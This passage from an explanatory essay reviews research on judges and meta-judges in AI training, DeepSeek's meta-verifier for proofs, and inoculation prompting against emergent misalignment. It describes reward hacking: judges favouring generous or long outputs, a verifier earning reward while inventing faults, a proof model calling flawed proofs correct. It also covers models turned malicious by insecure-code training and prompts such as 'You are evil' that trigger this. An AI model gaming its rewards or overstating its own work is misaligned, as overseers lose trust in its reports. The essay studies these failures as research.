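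The meta-judge received no training of its own and changed only because it shared a network with the actor and the judge. At first, it preferred the judgement that gave the higher score in 63% of cases, and after one round of training this rose to 98%. Training the judge on the meta-judge's preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it read first, and the researchers attribute the lack of further progress to this bias.

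Training at lower levels did carry over to a higher one, as Demski expects when levels share internal parts, but it carried over a fault. The meta-judge nearly always preferred the more generous judgement, much like a summary assistant that discounts harsh scores to make its own work look better. Nobody was giving feedback at the meta-judge's level to correct this.

The judge also favoured long answers, and the meta-judge favoured long judgements. To counter this, the researchers added two hand-written rules. One selected shorter answers when scores were close, and the other discarded training examples with very long judgements.

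### Principles that have to fit the answers

The three-role model had almost no source of correction outside itself. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek have built judges that do have one. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that writes its own principles for what a good answer to each question should do, then criticises the candidate answers by those principles and scores them.

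The researchers first tested whether such principles help existing models pick the better answer. In one condition, each model wrote its own principles. In another, the researchers used principles from GPT-4o and kept only those that had led to the choice known to be right.

| Judge and type of question | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
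| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma, following instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Unfiltered principles helped in only one of four cases. Filtered principles always helped, but the filter used the right choice, so some of the gain may have come from principles that hinted at it.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained their model to write principles that lead to right choices. The model earned 1 point if its scores put the known best answer first and lost 1 point otherwise, but nobody rated the principles. The trained model averaged 69.9% across four sets of tests, and 67.5% when the researchers left out the principles. Adding up the scores from 32 separate judgements raised the average to 71.0%. It rose to 72.8% when a second model, trained to predict whether a judgement would be right, first discarded the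 half of the 32 it rated worse.

The same labels, which record only which answer is better, thus trained the system to write principles, judge answers and judge those judgements. This modestly supports Demski's idea that feedback at one level is evidence about the levels above. But every part learned whatever best reproduced the labels. If raters favoured longer answers, a principle that rewarded length would earn points, and the further model would learn to keep the judgements that relied on it.

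A right choice also did not seem to guarantee good reasons. While preparing the training data, Liu and colleagues sometimes told the model the right choice in advance. The model then sometimes took shortcuts to that choice in its criticisms, especially on reasoning tasks.

### Checking criticisms of proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in mathematics, where experts can say what a good reason is. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they wanted a model that could write sound proofs as well as reach correct final answers. They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was badly flawed. At first the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to an expert's, so it could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed.

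To close this gap, experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward is

R = format × score × analysis,

where the first factor is 1 if the verifier sets out its answer correctly, the second is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, and the third is the meta-verifier's opinion of the analysis. Because the factors multiply, a perfect score with invented faults can now earn nothing.

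With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Feedback about judging seems to have improved the verifier's reasons without changing the accuracy of its verdicts. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the rise could be a better fit to the meta-verifier's mistakes, as with the gains in proxy scores that had no matching gain in gold scores.

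Shao and colleagues then trained the proof-writing model to judge its own proofs. They had noticed that it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found faults. The proof now determines 76% of the model's reward, and the model's own analysis of the proof determines the other 24%. The analysis earns reward only if the score it gives the proof is close to the verifier's and its reasons are sound.

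| Proof, as the verifier scores it | Reward for an accurate self-analysis | Most it can earn by claiming the proof is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (badly flawed) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (rigorous) | 1 | 1 |

The model always earns more reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and still more for fixing it. After training, it could improve its proofs over several attempts by finding and fixing faults. With a lot of computing power, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier. But the results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of its success was due to the meta-verifier.

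The verifier also needed fewer human labels as training went on. Experts took a long time to score difficult proofs, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely, and the researchers say that its labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

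It worked because checking a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues add that models learn to do this checking from fewer examples. This supports the hope that a higher level can sometimes be easier to learn than the one below it, and that people may be able to contribute more there than Shah feared.

Much of what made this possible for proofs is missing for values. Experts can nearly always agree whether a step in a proof follows from the one before, so they can usually settle whether a reported fault is real. A meta-verifier can likewise check a complaint that a news summary gives the wrong date by looking in the article. But if a critic complains that the summary puts brevity before accuracy, looking in the article won't settle whether that was wrong. The summary assistant could use DeepSeek's method for the first kind of complaint, but for the second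 its meta-verifier would have to learn from people's opinions, with all their biases.

### An instruction that changes what training teaches

Sharing can also happen unintentionally. A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that the model learns from the examples what sort of assistant to be, not just how to write code. The feedback and the damage are both at level 1.

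Changing how the model interprets the training examples can limit the damage. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. The responses in the examples stay the same, but they show a model following instructions. This resembles telling the summary assistant that certain scores came from hungry raters.

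*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (October 2025) includes a test of the method with harmless traits. The researchers trained a model to give answers that were both playful and brief, treating brevity as the unwanted trait. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training, but hardly any briefer.

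The effect depended on how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training. Training taught more of the trait when the instruction was weak, and could push the trait below its original level when the instruction was very strong. This makes sense if the model learns from the difference between what it would have done under the instruction and what the examples show.

The unwanted behaviour can still be triggered, however. The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models showed no emergent misalignment when they had no standing instruction, or one that asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. But "You are evil" easily triggered it. Instructions to write insecure code also triggered it to some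 degree, and so, more surprisingly, did instructions to write secure code. The models had learned to be malicious under broader conditions than the researchers had named.

The method also requires an instruction that brings out the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the usual instructions often failed to do this in several tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten new wordings, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." For some other traits, the instructions had little effect, as the researchers expected.

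These results give some support to Shah's view that simple training can produce a subtle understanding of instructions. Nobody designed these models to interpret their training examples, yet a single sentence of context changed what they learned. But the people who write that sentence must already know what is wrong with the examples. Designers who have not noticed that their raters favour longer answers, for example, would have no reason to inoculate the model against that bias.

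### The number of levels, and fixed points

The three-role model and DeepSeek's system for proofs each have an actor, a judge and a meta-judge, which evaluates the judge's judgements. None of these experiments adds a fourth role. In the three-role model, the meta-judge received no feedback, and its preference for generous scores went uncorrected. DeepSeek's meta-verifier did learn from experts, but only to match their scores. It could therefore get full reward by giving an analysis the right score while inventing faults in it, the same loophole that Shao and colleagues had closed for the verifier. Closing it for the meta-verifier would take another model to check its work, or more work from the experts.

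Neither system reached a fixed point. The three-role model's win rate still rose 4 points in its last round, but so many answers already scored near 5 that its judge had little room to score better ones higher. If every answer scored 5, the rule for close scores would always select the shortest, and further rounds would only train the model to write shorter answers.

DeepSeek's model for writing proofs comes closer in one respect, because it can revise a proof until it finds no more faults in it. But this process applies only to the proof. People wrote the scoring guides for the verifier and the meta-verifier before training began, and training could not revise them.
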